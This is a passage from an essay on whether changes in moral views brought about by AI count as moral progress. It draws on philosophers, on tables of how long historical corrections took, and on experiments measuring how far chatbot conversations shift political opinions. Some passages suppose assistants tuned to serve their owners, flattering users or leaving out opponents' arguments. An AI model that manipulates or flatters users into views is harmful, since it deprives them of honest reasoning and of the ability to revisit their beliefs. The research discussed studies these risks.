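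Scott Alexander's sceptic also doubts that societies converged independently. Important people in France, Russia, China and Nigeria all wear ties, but nobody infers that ties are objectively correct. India's parliament resembles Britain's because Britain ruled India. Copying makes agreement weaker evidence, as it does when voters copy a leader. Suppose a society has an 80 per cent chance of adopting liberal values if they are correct and a 50 per cent chance if they are not. Ten societies are then about 110 times as likely to adopt them independently if the values are correct as if they are not (1.6 to the tenth power). If eight of the ten copied the other two, the agreement is only about 2.6 times as likely.

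Another explanation for the trend is wealth. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Scott Alexander quotes, observes that richer countries hold more of these values and that countries adopt more of them as they grow richer. The sceptic in the dialogue adds that virtue is easy for people who face no temptation. In her example, the American South could grow cotton and developed a racist ideology to justify slavery, while the North, where cotton would not grow, rejected slavery without ever being tempted by it. She expects people to suddenly start respecting animals once someone invents vat-grown meat.

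Huemer could accept much of this, because people may find it easier to recognise an error they no longer profit from. The sceptic sees more symmetry, since many modern values also depend on modern conditions and would disappear in a catastrophe. Still, she concedes that one moral concern, perhaps preventing harm, may always have been the one that would win if all else were equal. Sauer, who believes in moral progress but not in moral facts independent of human minds, rejects the realist argument for another reason. He thinks cultures have largely agreed on basic values all along, which leaves no convergence to explain.

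Abolition passes Huemer's test easily, since it fits the wider trend. The ban on factory farming could pass if the assistants acted like his reformers and reasoned with less bias than the people they talked to. But Huemer accepts that someone's moral beliefs would lose credibility if we discovered that "a capricious hypnotist" had implanted them, and an assistant that its owner has tuned to serve the owner's interests is more like the hypnotist. His reformers persuade people partly because they reason well, whereas a company might make a model persuasive without making it wise. AI would also make convergence weaker evidence, because if a few models advise people in every country, values may converge whether or not they are correct.

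### Removing a bias and trying the result

In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2013) starts from the same problem of circularity. She asks how we can know that the nineteenth century's near-worldwide turn against slavery was moral learning "without begging the question in favor of our current beliefs". As a pragmatist, she judges moral ideas largely by what happens when people live by them. She gives a central role to contention, in which people use argument, lawsuits, protest or even revolution to challenge the rules that govern their relationships.

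Her later work turns this approach into a two-part test. A change in values counts as learning if it came from removing a known bias and the new arrangement then worked in practice. The first part avoids circularity because we can recognise a bias without knowing the right answer. A slaveholder deciding whether slavery is just is like a landlord judging a dispute with his own tenant, which nobody would allow. Before deciding who is right, we can say that a debate that forces him to answer enslaved people and their allies is better than one he holds with other slaveholders. The second part resembles an experiment. If defenders of slavery predict that freed people won't work, a country can test that prediction by freeing them.

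The weak point is the word "worked", because a planter who lost his fortune could say that emancipation had failed. To answer him without assuming that he is wrong, Anderson has to appeal to problems that both sides recognise, or insist that everyone's experience of the arrangement counts, including that of the people it freed. The second option assumes some moral equality, which is modest compared with the whole of liberalism, but a committed slaveholder would have rejected it.

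Her test does separate the two versions of the farming example. People who eat meat have an interest in believing that cheap meat is harmless. An assistant works against this known bias if it describes how the animals live and asks a user whether the price of chicken is affecting his judgement, but reinforces it if it tells him not to worry about animals. The test could therefore accept the ban and reject the opposite change, even though both came from conversations with AI.

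The ban would still have to work in practice, and it would take years to learn whether farmers found other jobs and people could afford to eat well. If AI changed people's minds again before then, neither belief would have been properly tested. Disputes also usually happen where opponents can see them. A farmer can reply to a pamphlet or a lawsuit, but he couldn't reply to what an AI says in ten million private conversations because he wouldn't see it.

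### Careful reasoning and competition for status

Wei Dai sets a much stricter standard. He counts a change as moral progress only if it comes from careful philosophical reasoning about what our values should be, because he does not see how else we could know that it was an improvement. He attributes most moral change to status instead, describing morality as in large part a game in which people gain standing by holding and enforcing the views their group admires. Competition then amplifies whichever motivations the group happened to reward. If a sect admires self-denial, a member who fasts for one day earns respect, and the next has to fast for two, without anyone needing to ask whether fasting is good. He adds that people rarely discuss this, because admitting that you hold a moral view for status lowers your status.

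He applies the same suspicion to his own circle, an online community that rewards members for noticing others' careless reasoning. He thinks the community was lucky to find a game that rewards the right thing, but admits that to outsiders the game must look as absurd as any other.

Abolition does badly by this standard. Many abolitionists appealed to scripture or natural rights, and Wei Dai has posted an argument, written by an AI model under his direction, that natural rights rested on vague appeals to God, nature or intuition. So abolition may be an improvement that its supporters had not shown to be one. Most people are more certain that slavery is wrong than of any philosophical argument, so they may take this as a reason to doubt the standard. Wei Dai could reply that slaveholders also felt certain.

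In the forum exchange about humanity's interim strategy, Ngo treated careful reasoning as only one source of moral progress, alongside activism that keeps societies free, the psychology of moral thinking, and practices such as therapy and meditation that help people understand their own motives. Wei Dai replied that the shortage of careful reasoning is what currently holds progress back.

Another commenter doubted that moral questions have answers to reason towards. "How many people live in Sweden?" is also vague, the commenter argued, but we could agree on exact definitions of a person and of the border and then count. Any definition of "should", however, would raise the question of why we should adopt it. Wei Dai found this view plausible but uncertain, and thought that settling it would take more philosophy.

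A more practical difficulty is that there is no agreed way to recognise careful reasoning, and until there is, each group will certify its own arguments as careful. Wei Dai himself thinks that finding one would take a breakthrough in the understanding of philosophical reasoning, convincing enough for everyone to accept.

His standard allows AI to bring about a correction if it helps people reason carefully and they don't simply take its word. But an assistant that praises users for their opinions would give each of them an admiring audience, and the competition for status could speed up. Without the breakthrough, we can't be confident that either the argument against factory farming or the opposite argument was sound rather than merely persuasive, so we can't yet use his standard to call either change a correction. The standard does give people a reason to avoid commitments they couldn't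 undo, because they may later find out they were wrong.

### Living together without agreement

In *Societal and technological progress*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind but writing in a personal capacity, reject what they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. This axiom holds that rational people with enough time and information, and free from bias and coercion, would end up agreeing on a single ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel axiom, which mathematicians can replace to obtain a different but consistent geometry. They also argue that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.

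Leibo and colleagues take their alternative from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large, many-coloured quilt rather than seeing some deep truth more clearly. The patches are communities with different values, and the stitches are the conventions, courts and legislatures that let them coexist. Members of a parliament may disagree about nearly everything and still pass laws if they follow its procedures. Leibo and colleagues therefore ask "How can we live together?" instead of asking which values are correct.

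Abolition is a hard case for this answer. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that social stability can rest on coercion or habit. If living together means only avoiding violent conflict, a slave society passes the test during its peaceful decades, and American abolition fails it because it took a civil war. But they also want societies to flourish, and they oppose letting any group become powerful enough to dominate the others. Slaveholders dominated enslaved people completely and gave them no part in negotiating the terms on which they lived. If a slaveholder asked why enslaved people should have a part, the researchers couldn't appeal to a timeless moral truth. They could only say that protections for pluralism are human inventions worth defending because they make coexistence possible.

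Under this approach, the test in the farming example would be whether farmers, meat-eaters and vegetarians could all live under the ban and whether they had any say in how the assistants behaved, rather than whether the new belief was true. Leibo and colleagues recommend specialised AI systems that different communities can adapt, with authority over them spread among users, developers, platforms and regulators. They would worry about one assistant that persuaded a whole country of a single view, even an attractive one.

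They also consider AI powerful enough to manipulate or ignore the feedback people give it. They propose decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it. That would be valuable, but they offer it as a design goal and do not demonstrate a mechanism that achieves it.

### Whether people can still object and reverse the change

Someone who can't choose between these answers can still ask whether people are able to hear objections to a change and reverse it. Huemer's reformers have no effect on a society that never hears them. Anderson's test requires opponents who can challenge a new arrangement and a public that can abandon it if it fails. Wei Dai's philosophers may need centuries, and their conclusions will be useless if nobody can act on them by then. Under Leibo's approach, a community that loses a negotiation has to be able to reopen it. A change that takes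 away these abilities might still be an improvement, but people would no longer be able to find out whether it was.

This standard treats slavery and abolition differently. American slave states punished people for circulating antislavery writings. After abolition, defenders of slavery could still publish their views, and the constitution could still be amended. The standard allows reversal to be difficult, as it usually is with constitutional rights, as long as argument can start the process. Americans, for example, repealed the constitutional prohibition of alcohol in 1933.

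The ban on factory farming passes the test if users of the assistants still encounter the farmers' case, in a form that farmers would recognise as their own, and if a later majority could repeal the law. It fails if the assistants leave that case out, or if people have come to depend on the assistants so heavily that they dismiss objections from anyone else. The second failure is harder to detect, because no law forbids the objections and every newspaper remains open. Researchers could look for it by presenting people with the strongest objections through a source other than their assistant and recording whether anyone reconsiders.

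A society can meet this standard and still be wrong, since people who hear every objection may reject the good ones. Reversing a law also does nothing for those who suffered under it. The standard can't show that a particular change was a correction, but it identifies what AI would have to damage to prevent future corrections. Institutions therefore have to respond before objections stop reaching people or stop making any difference to them, and a comparison of speeds should use that point as the deadline.

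## How long past corrections took

If institutions have to respond before objections stop reaching people, we need to know how long their responses have usually taken. The start of a correction is harder to date than a change in law. The correction lags below run from the first organised objection, or the nearest thing to one, to the change in law or official practice.

Most of the dates come from official histories or from the laws and judgments themselves. The British campaign against the slave trade began in 1787, when Thomas Clarkson, Granville Sharp and others founded a society to oppose it, according to UK Parliament's *1807 Abolition of the Slave Trade*. UK Parliament's *The West Indian colonies and emancipation* covers the later stages. For the United States, The New York Review of Books dates the world's first antislavery society to 1775, and the National Archives' *13th Amendment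 to the U.S. Constitution* gives the date of final abolition. The historian Mark Largent's *The Greatest Curse of the Race* (2002) covers compulsory sterilisation in a single state, Oregon.

| Case | Start | End | Lag in years | Source of dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery | 1787, society against the slave trade | 1833, Slavery Abolition Act; 1838, full freedom | 46; 51 | UK Parliament; UK Parliament |
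| American slavery | 1775, Philadelphia antislavery society | 1865, Thirteenth Amendment | 90 | The New York Review of Books; National Archives |
| Votes for American women | 1848, Seneca Falls convention | 1920, Nineteenth Amendment | 72 | The convention's declaration; the amendment |
| Eugenic sterilisation in Oregon | 1913, campaign for a referendum | 1983, repeal | 70 | Largent |
| Homosexuality as a mental disorder (US) | 1950, Mattachine Society, a gay rights group | 1973, psychiatrists' association removes the diagnosis | 23 | The two organisations' records |
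| Laws against gay sex (US) | 1950, Mattachine Society | 2003, *Lawrence v. Texas* | 53 | The society's records; the judgment |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1925, Surgeon General's conference | 1996, ban for road vehicles | 71 | The conference's proceedings; the Clean Air Act |
| Same-sex marriage (US) | 1970, two men in Minnesota apply for a licence and later sue | 2015, *Obergefell v. Hodges* | 45 | The judgments in the two cases |

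The median is about 60 years, or roughly two generations, but these are famous cases and not a random sample.

Homosexuality appears twice because different bodies had to agree to each correction. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker reported that experts could not tell gay men from straight men by their results on personality tests. Activists began disrupting the American Psychiatric Association's meetings in 1970, and its board removed the diagnosis in 1973. Ending the criminal laws required action by each state's legislature or by the Supreme Court, which upheld such laws in 1986 and struck them down in 2003. Britain has one national parliament and moved faster. A government committee recommended decriminalisation in 1957, and Parliament enacted it for England and Wales in 1967.

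Nobody thought it was good to poison children, so leaded petrol is not really a value error. At the 1925 conference, Alice Hamilton and other public health scientists warned that lead from exhaust fumes would accumulate in people's bodies. The manufacturers answered that nobody had proved any harm to the public, and they paid for most of the research for the next four decades. The correction still took 71 years, so agreement about values does not guarantee a quick one.

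### Abolition

In 1688 four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a petition against slavery that appealed to the Golden Rule. According to the National Park Service's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery*, the local meeting found the issue fundamental and just but too weighty to judge, and sent the petition to a regional meeting, which sent it on to the yearly meeting. The yearly meeting resolved to send it to London, but there is no direct evidence that it did. The petition lay forgotten until 1844. Religion in America's *Francis Pastorius, Germantown, and the First Petition to Abolish Slavery* dates the Philadelphia Quakers' ban on members owning slaves to 1776, 88 years after the petition.

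The Quakers were a favourable setting for self-correction. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that they made more room for dissenters than other denominations did. He thinks the delay, among Quakers and elsewhere, came from people not acting on their views. Many people in eighteenth-century Britain were horrified when they learned about the slave trade but did nothing. Brown compares them to people today who know that meat production is cruel and eat meat anyway. In his account, the American Revolution changed this because British and American politicians began to blame each other for slavery, which made it a political issue. Until then, people had kept quiet about slavery because everyone except enslaved people benefited from it.

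Despite an organised campaign, Parliament took 16 years to abolish the slave trade after William Wilberforce's first bill failed in 1791. Understanding Slavery's *The anti-slavery campaign* reports that the Commons voted for abolition in 1792 but the Lords blocked it, and gives the successful revolution in Haiti much of the credit for the 1807 Act. Most campaigners expected slavery itself to decline once the trade had stopped. When it didn't, Brown explains, they proposed a register of enslaved people to detect smuggling, then milder treatment, then gradual emancipation, and demanded immediate freedom only after the planters had refused to cooperate.

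The Slavery Abolition Act received royal assent on 28 August 1833 (Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, 2021). It set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders and nothing for the people they had enslaved. On 1 August 1834, about 750,000 people in the West Indies formally became free, but in most colonies they still had to work for their former masters as "apprentices". The Quaker Joseph Sturge toured the islands in 1836 and 1837 to gather evidence that apprenticeship was as bad as slavery (Historic England, *Slavery After 1807*). The colonial assemblies abolished apprenticeship in 1838.

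#### Whether argument or resistance did more

Anderson, whose test for moral learning looks for the removal of a known bias, argues in *Moral bias and corrective practices* (2015) that white abolitionists' abstract arguments moved few slaveholders. A slaveholder could accept the Golden Rule, or the equality of all people before God, and still deny that it counted against slavery in this world. Asking him to imagine himself as a slave failed for similar reasons. Looking for the most coherent set of moral beliefs did not help much either, because many abolitionists shared the slaveholders' racist and authoritarian assumptions.

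In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson discusses Condorcet, who formulated the jury theorem and opposed slavery. She points out that he wanted women to have equal rights at once. He admitted that slavery violated the rights of enslaved people, but wanted most of them to wait decades for their freedom so that the economy and the slaveholders would not be ruined. Anderson concludes that he was biased, since he would not have accepted such a delay for white women.

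Anderson thinks resistance did more than argument. Slaveholders wrote at length that slaves lived better than wage workers in the North, but enslaved people kept escaping north, and free workers did not go south to be enslaved. Other enslaved people broke tools or left the plantation without a pass. In Anderson's view, moral rules are those that everyone living under them could accept, so each act of resistance was evidence that slavery was wrong as well as pressure to end it. Abolitionists added petitions and boycotts of slave-grown sugar, which made it harder for those in power to carry on as usual. The historian Margaret Washington also sees limits to argument, saying in PBS's *Margaret Washington on moral suasion* that abolitionists expected to persuade basically good people and did not realise how deeply slavery was embedded in the country's economy and politics.

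Critics reply that Anderson draws a general rule from the history of one country. Britain ended slavery by an Act of Parliament, after about a fifth of people over 15 had signed petitions. Critics also point out that animals and small children gained legal protection without any mass resistance of their own. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson 2014) partly answers the first objection, because it also covers Haiti and Jamaica and argues that freed people's disputes over the terms of their work shaped what others understood by freedom. The British case also involved more than persuasion, since tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica revolted about 20 months before the Act. The objection about animals and children is harder to answer, and it suggests that resistance by the victims speeds up a correction but is not always necessary.

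Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, found little evidence to settle whether moral progress happens because large numbers of people reason their way to better beliefs. To establish that it does, a historian would have to show that the same people who learned new facts or heard new arguments later changed their moral views, and that nothing else, such as rising incomes or pressure to conform, caused both. No one has done this for slavery. Laboratory studies offer weak support. Defenders of the claim cite an experiment in which the order in which people read moral dilemmas shifted their judgements by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Small shifts could add up over the years, but Rehren and Blunden know of no study that followed people long enough to find out.

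They conclude that we don't know whether reasoning directly causes moral progress. They leave open the possibility that a few people may reason their way to a new view, which then spreads by other means, such as law or the prestige of those who hold it. Anderson's claim about resistance would have to pass the same causal tests, and evidence from a few national histories can't pass them either.

#### The American war

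War ended slavery in the United States. The number of enslaved people had grown more than fivefold while abolitionists campaigned, from 697,624 in the 1790 census to 3,953,760 in the 1860 census. Few people expected slavery to end quickly. According to a historian's talk in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, the *Chicago Tribune*, a radical antislavery newspaper, declared in 1858 that "no man living" would see slavery end.

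Lincoln won the presidency in 1860, and southern states seceded rather than accept the result. His Emancipation Proclamation of 1863 covered only areas in rebellion. The Senate passed the Thirteenth Amendment in April 1864, but the House did not pass it until January 1865. The vote there was 119 to 56, and the Confederate states had no members present to oppose it. *New estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (2024) puts the war's deaths at 698,000. The amendment followed constitutional procedure, but the Union army made it possible. A defender of institutions can count Britain as a success, but should not count the American case as ordinary institutional self-correction.

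### Eugenic sterilisation

Unlike slavery, an old practice that new movements attacked, compulsory sterilisation was new in the twentieth century. Many of its promoters were scientists who thought they were making society more rational. Indiana passed the first law in 1907, aimed at people in institutions whom doctors judged to be hereditary criminals or mentally deficient. About thirty states had such laws by the mid-1930s, and over the century they sterilised more than 60,000 people.

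Geneticists could have seen early on that the policy would not work even by its supporters' standards. Suppose a recessive gene causes some condition, so that only people with two copies of the gene have it, and suppose it affects one person in 100. The gene's frequency q is then 0.1, because 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If no affected person ever has children, the frequency after n generations is

q / (1 + nq).

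Sterilising everyone with the condition would take 22 generations, or about 550 years, to reduce it from one person in 100 to one in 1,000, and 90 generations to reduce it to one in 10,000. It is slow because about 18 people in 100 are healthy carriers with a single copy of the gene, and they are not sterilised.

The geneticist R. C. Punnett published a calculation of this kind in 1917. It refuted the promise of quick results even on the eugenicists' mistaken assumption that a single gene caused "feeble-mindedness". But Punnett favoured the goal, and concluded that eugenicists would need a way to identify carriers. Someone who thought the state should not decide who may have children would have drawn a very different conclusion from the same numbers.

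Ten years later the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, by eight votes to one. Harry Laughlin, who ran the Eugenics Record Office in New York, gave written testimony that Carrie Buck's supposed defects were hereditary, though he had never met her. Free institutions rely on opponents to expose weak evidence, but Buck's own lawyer called no witnesses and nobody in the courtroom seriously challenged the testimony. After the judgment more states adopted sterilisation laws, and surgeons performed more sterilisations.

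Scientists changed course before the law did. The Carnegie Institution funded Laughlin's office and had outside experts review the office's work in 1935. They found its records useless for the study of human heredity, and the office closed at the end of 1939. In 1942 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that allowed the sterilisation of repeat offenders, but it did not overrule *Buck v. Bell*. States went on sterilising people for decades after the scientific case for it had collapsed, and Virginia kept its law until 1974.

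Voters in Oregon had seen the problem much earlier. Largent recounts that the governor vetoed a sterilisation bill in 1909, and that when the legislature passed another in 1913, opponents forced a referendum and won it. The legislature passed a new law in 1917. A court struck it down in 1921, and two years later legislators replaced it with a version that lasted until 1983. The voters had detected the error almost at once, but their correction held for only four years. This counts against the idea that institutions make up for each other's failures, because legislators brought sterilisation back after both the referendum and the court ruling.

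### Same-sex marriage

Public opinion on same-sex marriage changed unusually fast. When Gallup first asked Americans about it in 1996, 27 per cent thought the law should recognise such marriages. Support was 40 per cent in 2009 and 60 per cent in May 2015, a month before the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide. Support rose by an average of about 1.7 percentage points a year from 1996 to 2015, and by more than 3 points a year from 2009 to 2015. From 2021 to 2025 it stayed between 68 and 71 per cent.

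Opinion in a country can change without anyone changing their mind, because older people die and younger people with other views grow up. This generational replacement could account for at most about 18 of the 33 points by which American support for same-sex marriage rose between 1996 and 2015. About a third of American adults in 2015 had been under 18 in 1996. Suppose 75 per cent of them supported same-sex marriage, and suppose none of the older two-thirds had changed their minds since 1996, which would put support in that group at perhaps 30 per cent after the deaths of the oldest opponents. Total support in 2015 would then have been 45 per cent, 18 points above the 1996 level. At least 15 points therefore came from adults who changed their minds, and this is a low estimate because some of the younger people had changed theirs too.

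The sociologist Dawn Baunach made a more careful calculation in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage* (2011), using survey data from 1988 to 2006. She attributed roughly two-thirds of the shift to changes of view within generations and one-third to younger generations replacing older ones. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 14 per cent of all adults said they had once opposed same-sex marriage and now supported it. The most common reason they gave was knowing someone who was gay.

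This looks like an effect of pluralism, with people learning from the lives of those around them. But Rehren and Blunden warn that the causation may run the other way, since people who have already become more tolerant may be more willing to make gay friends, and gay people may be more willing to confide in them. People's explanations of why they changed their minds are also not always reliable. The polls show that millions of adults can reverse a moral view within twenty years, but not how many did so because of an argument.

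### Which stage took longest

We can divide each case into four stages. Noticing runs from an early recorded objection to the start date in the table above. Contesting lasts until officials first vote for or order the change that finally succeeds. Deciding lasts until that change becomes law or official policy, and enforcing lasts until practice roughly matches it.

| Case | Noticing | Contesting | Deciding | Enforcing |
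|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slavery | 99 (from 1688) | 46 | under 1 | 5 (to 1838) |
| American slavery | 87 (from 1688) | 89 | under 2 | 76 (to 1941) |
| Votes for American women | 72 (from 1776) | 70 | 2 | 45 (to 1965) |
| Sterilisation in Oregon | 4 (from 1909) | 70 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Homosexuality as a disorder | 26 (from 1924) | 23 | under 1 | 14 (to 1987) |
| Laws against gay sex | 26 (from 1924) | 53 | under 1 | under 1 |
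| Leaded petrol | 3 (from 1922) | 48 | 17 | 6 (to 1996) |
| Same-sex marriage | 17 (from 1953) | 45 | under 1 | under 1 |

In 1776 Abigail Adams wrote to her husband John, the future president, that women would not feel bound by laws in which they had no voice. Many Black women in the South could not vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Southern employers kept many Black workers in forced labour through debts and criminal convictions, and the federal government began to prosecute this systematically only in 1941. A gay rights society formed in Chicago in 1924, and police closed it within a year. In 1953 a gay magazine published an article on whether homosexuals should marry. After dropping homosexuality itself as a diagnosis, American psychiatrists kept a narrower one, for people distressed by their homosexuality, until 1987.

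Contesting took longest in five of the eight cases and noticing in the other three, though the gap is small for American slavery, women's suffrage and the psychiatric diagnosis. The noticing figures are the least reliable because they depend on which early objections survive in writing. Deciding took two years or less in every case except leaded petrol, where regulators began to reduce the lead content in 1973 and Congress did not ban it until 1990. Parliament would look slower if deciding were counted from the Commons' first vote against the slave trade, 41 years before the 1833 Act.

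A faster legislature would have saved little time in most of these cases, because most of the delay came from getting enough people, or the right people, to want the change. Anything that alters how people form their views could therefore shorten or extend the longest part of the process.

### How quickly laws spread and follow opinion

In *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), the political scientist Jack Walker dated the spread of 88 programmes, each adopted by at least twenty states. Programmes that began between 1870 and 1899 took 52 years on average to spread to all the states that adopted them. The average fell to 40 years for programmes from 1900 to 1929 and to 26 years for those from 1930 to 1966.

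Part of this acceleration is an illusion. A programme that began in 1940 had only about 25 years to spread before Walker stopped counting, so he could not have recorded a lag of 50 years. The time taken to reach the first twenty states is less distorted by this cutoff, and it fell much less, from about 23 years to 18. Later work suggests that speed also depends heavily on the type of policy. Sean Nicholson-Crotty found in *The Politics of Diffusion* (2009) that policies spread fastest when they attract public attention and are easy to understand, because politicians then gain by acting before they know whether a policy works.

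Errors can spread this fast too. Sterilisation laws spread to about thirty states in under thirty years. After Massachusetts began marrying same-sex couples in 2004, thirteen states banned such marriages in their constitutions later that year.

Devin Caughey and Christopher Warshaw measured how state policy follows public opinion in *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (2018), using data from 1936 to 2014. When a state's public became more liberal, its policies later tended to become more liberal too, especially on social issues. The effect in any one year was small, and large policy changes built up over many years. Suppose a state closes 5 per cent of the remaining gap between policy and opinion each year. Half the original gap would be left after about 14 years, and a quarter after about 27.

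Their results moderately support the objection from institutions. Responsiveness increased over the period, and much of it came from politicians who adapted while in office, so voters did not always have to replace them. But in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared 39 policies with majority opinion in each state and found that the two matched only about half the time. A government that follows opinion closely will also adopt policies based on the public's mistakes.

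### What the record leaves out

These cases all ended in a correction, because the time to correct an error can't be measured while the error persists. Suppose critics first challenged ten errors a century ago, and societies corrected four of them, after 20, 40, 60 and 80 years, while the other six persist. A historian who studies only the corrected errors will report an average lag of 50 years, although the median for all ten is more than 100 years and may be infinite. Our treatment of animals could be left out in the same way. In his comparison with meat, Brown writes that he would not be surprised if people 30, 50 or 120 years from now looked back on it with disbelief, but if they never do, historians will not count it among the corrections.

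A list of famous cases is also biased in the other direction, because mistakes that institutions correct within a year or two rarely become famous. We don't know which bias is larger.

The cases are also less independent than they look. Brown argues that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, and that Portugal, France and the Netherlands gave up the slave trade under British pressure. There are exceptions, since Vermont outlawed slavery in 1777, before Britain had an organised campaign, and enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolution. But if Brown is mostly right, the worldwide end of slavery is closer to one correction that spread than to dozens of separate ones. He also thinks abolition was not inevitable and slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century. Britain's lag of 51 years may therefore owe a lot to luck.

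Some corrections did not last. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, restored it in 1802 and abolished it again in 1848. New Jersey allowed women with property to vote after 1776 and took the vote away in 1807. The largest American reversal followed Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when federal troops protected the rights of freed people in the South. After the troops withdrew, southern states imposed segregation, known as Jim Crow, and used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to stop Black citizens from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904. The Fifteenth Amendment, which had guaranteed their right to vote since 1870, stayed in the constitution throughout. Sauer accepts that there will always be episodes of decline and thinks the overall direction is still upwards, but even if he is right, the reversal after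 Reconstruction lasted longer than most people's lives.

The choice of start date can affect the measured lag more than anything the institutions did. American slavery took 177 years to end if we count from the Germantown petition, 90 from the Philadelphia society, and 32 from 1833, when abolitionists founded a national organisation that demanded immediate emancipation. For same-sex marriage, the lag is 45 years from the Minnesota couple's application, 22 from the first favourable ruling by a state's highest court, in Hawaii in 1993, and 11 from the first legal weddings in Massachusetts. Someone can therefore make institutions look fast by counting from when a movement was already strong, or slow by counting from the first isolated objection.

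## How conversational AI changes political and moral views in experiments

In most of the historical cases, getting enough people to want the change took the longest. Researchers have measured how far a single conversation with an AI chatbot moves people's views. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and rate the statement again. A control group either skips the conversation or talks about something else. The researchers assign people to the groups at random, so the conversation very likely caused any large difference between the groups' later ratings. An average effect of 10 percentage points could mean that everyone moved by 10 points, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest did not move.

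### Political issues and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments with about 77,000 UK adults. The researchers tested 19 large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on 707 political issues, and told each model which position to argue for. Participants could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, but they averaged seven exchanges over nine minutes.

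In the average condition, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the chatbot's position, and it moved those who had initially disagreed by 15.2 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions they had tried would move people 15.9 points overall, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

In the British experiments, conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive messages over a generic one on controversial American issues. The British experiments may have found an advantage because they were large enough to detect small differences, but they also covered other issues in another country, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the setting.

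Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* the same month. In late summer 2024 they asked 2,306 Americans to rate their preference between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for one of the two. They told the chatbots to be respectful and factual and to acknowledge the person's views, according to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*. The conversations lasted about six minutes. David Rand, who worked on both papers, told Scientific American that people moved "a couple of percentage points" towards the chatbot's candidate. He considered this effect modest but substantially bigger than that of campaign advertisements.

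People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more than those who already agreed with it. Chatbots also moved voters in experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and in one on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the chatbots did not need to hide their purpose. The American effect may have been smaller than the British one because most voters had already heard a lot about Trump and Harris, while few people in Britain can have had firm views on all 707 issues.

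### AI against skilled human persuaders

These studies don't show whether a person could have done as well as the chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two directly, using newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Participants typed messages to a partner who argued for one of ten British policy positions, and nobody told them whether the partner was human. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

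The human persuaders came from four groups. Random laypeople were members of an online survey panel. Selected laypeople were the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 competitors. The elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

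| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Once the researchers allowed for chance, no individual layperson or debater was more persuasive than the AI was on average.

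The team then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims. But their effect rose by only about 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

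#### What happened when the AI had to slow down

The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. In the next test, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages short. The models did not follow word limits reliably, so the team reset the limit every day to bring the overall average into line:

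next limit = (E − pM) / (1 − p).

Here E is the average length the researchers wanted, p is the share of planned conversations already finished, and M is the AI's average so far. If they wanted an average of 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 by the halfway point, the next limit would be 42 words.

At this length and speed, the AI did only as well as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People who talked to the slower AI rated the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned from it each about 12 points lower, though they found it more human.

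This suggests that the AI's lead came from how much it could say in the time available, and that per word it was about as persuasive as a champion debater. The test changed length and speed together, so we can't know which mattered more. The rules also slowed the human persuaders, who could not paste in prepared text or type while their partner was typing. A campaigner with a file of ready-made answers might have narrowed the AI's lead. All the persuaders were strangers to their partners, and people may listen differently to a friend or a doctor.

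#### Persuading people to give money

People can change a survey rating without giving anything up, so the same team also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. Each participant received a £1 bonus, talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, and could then donate any part of the bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The researchers told the AI to explain what individual donations achieve.

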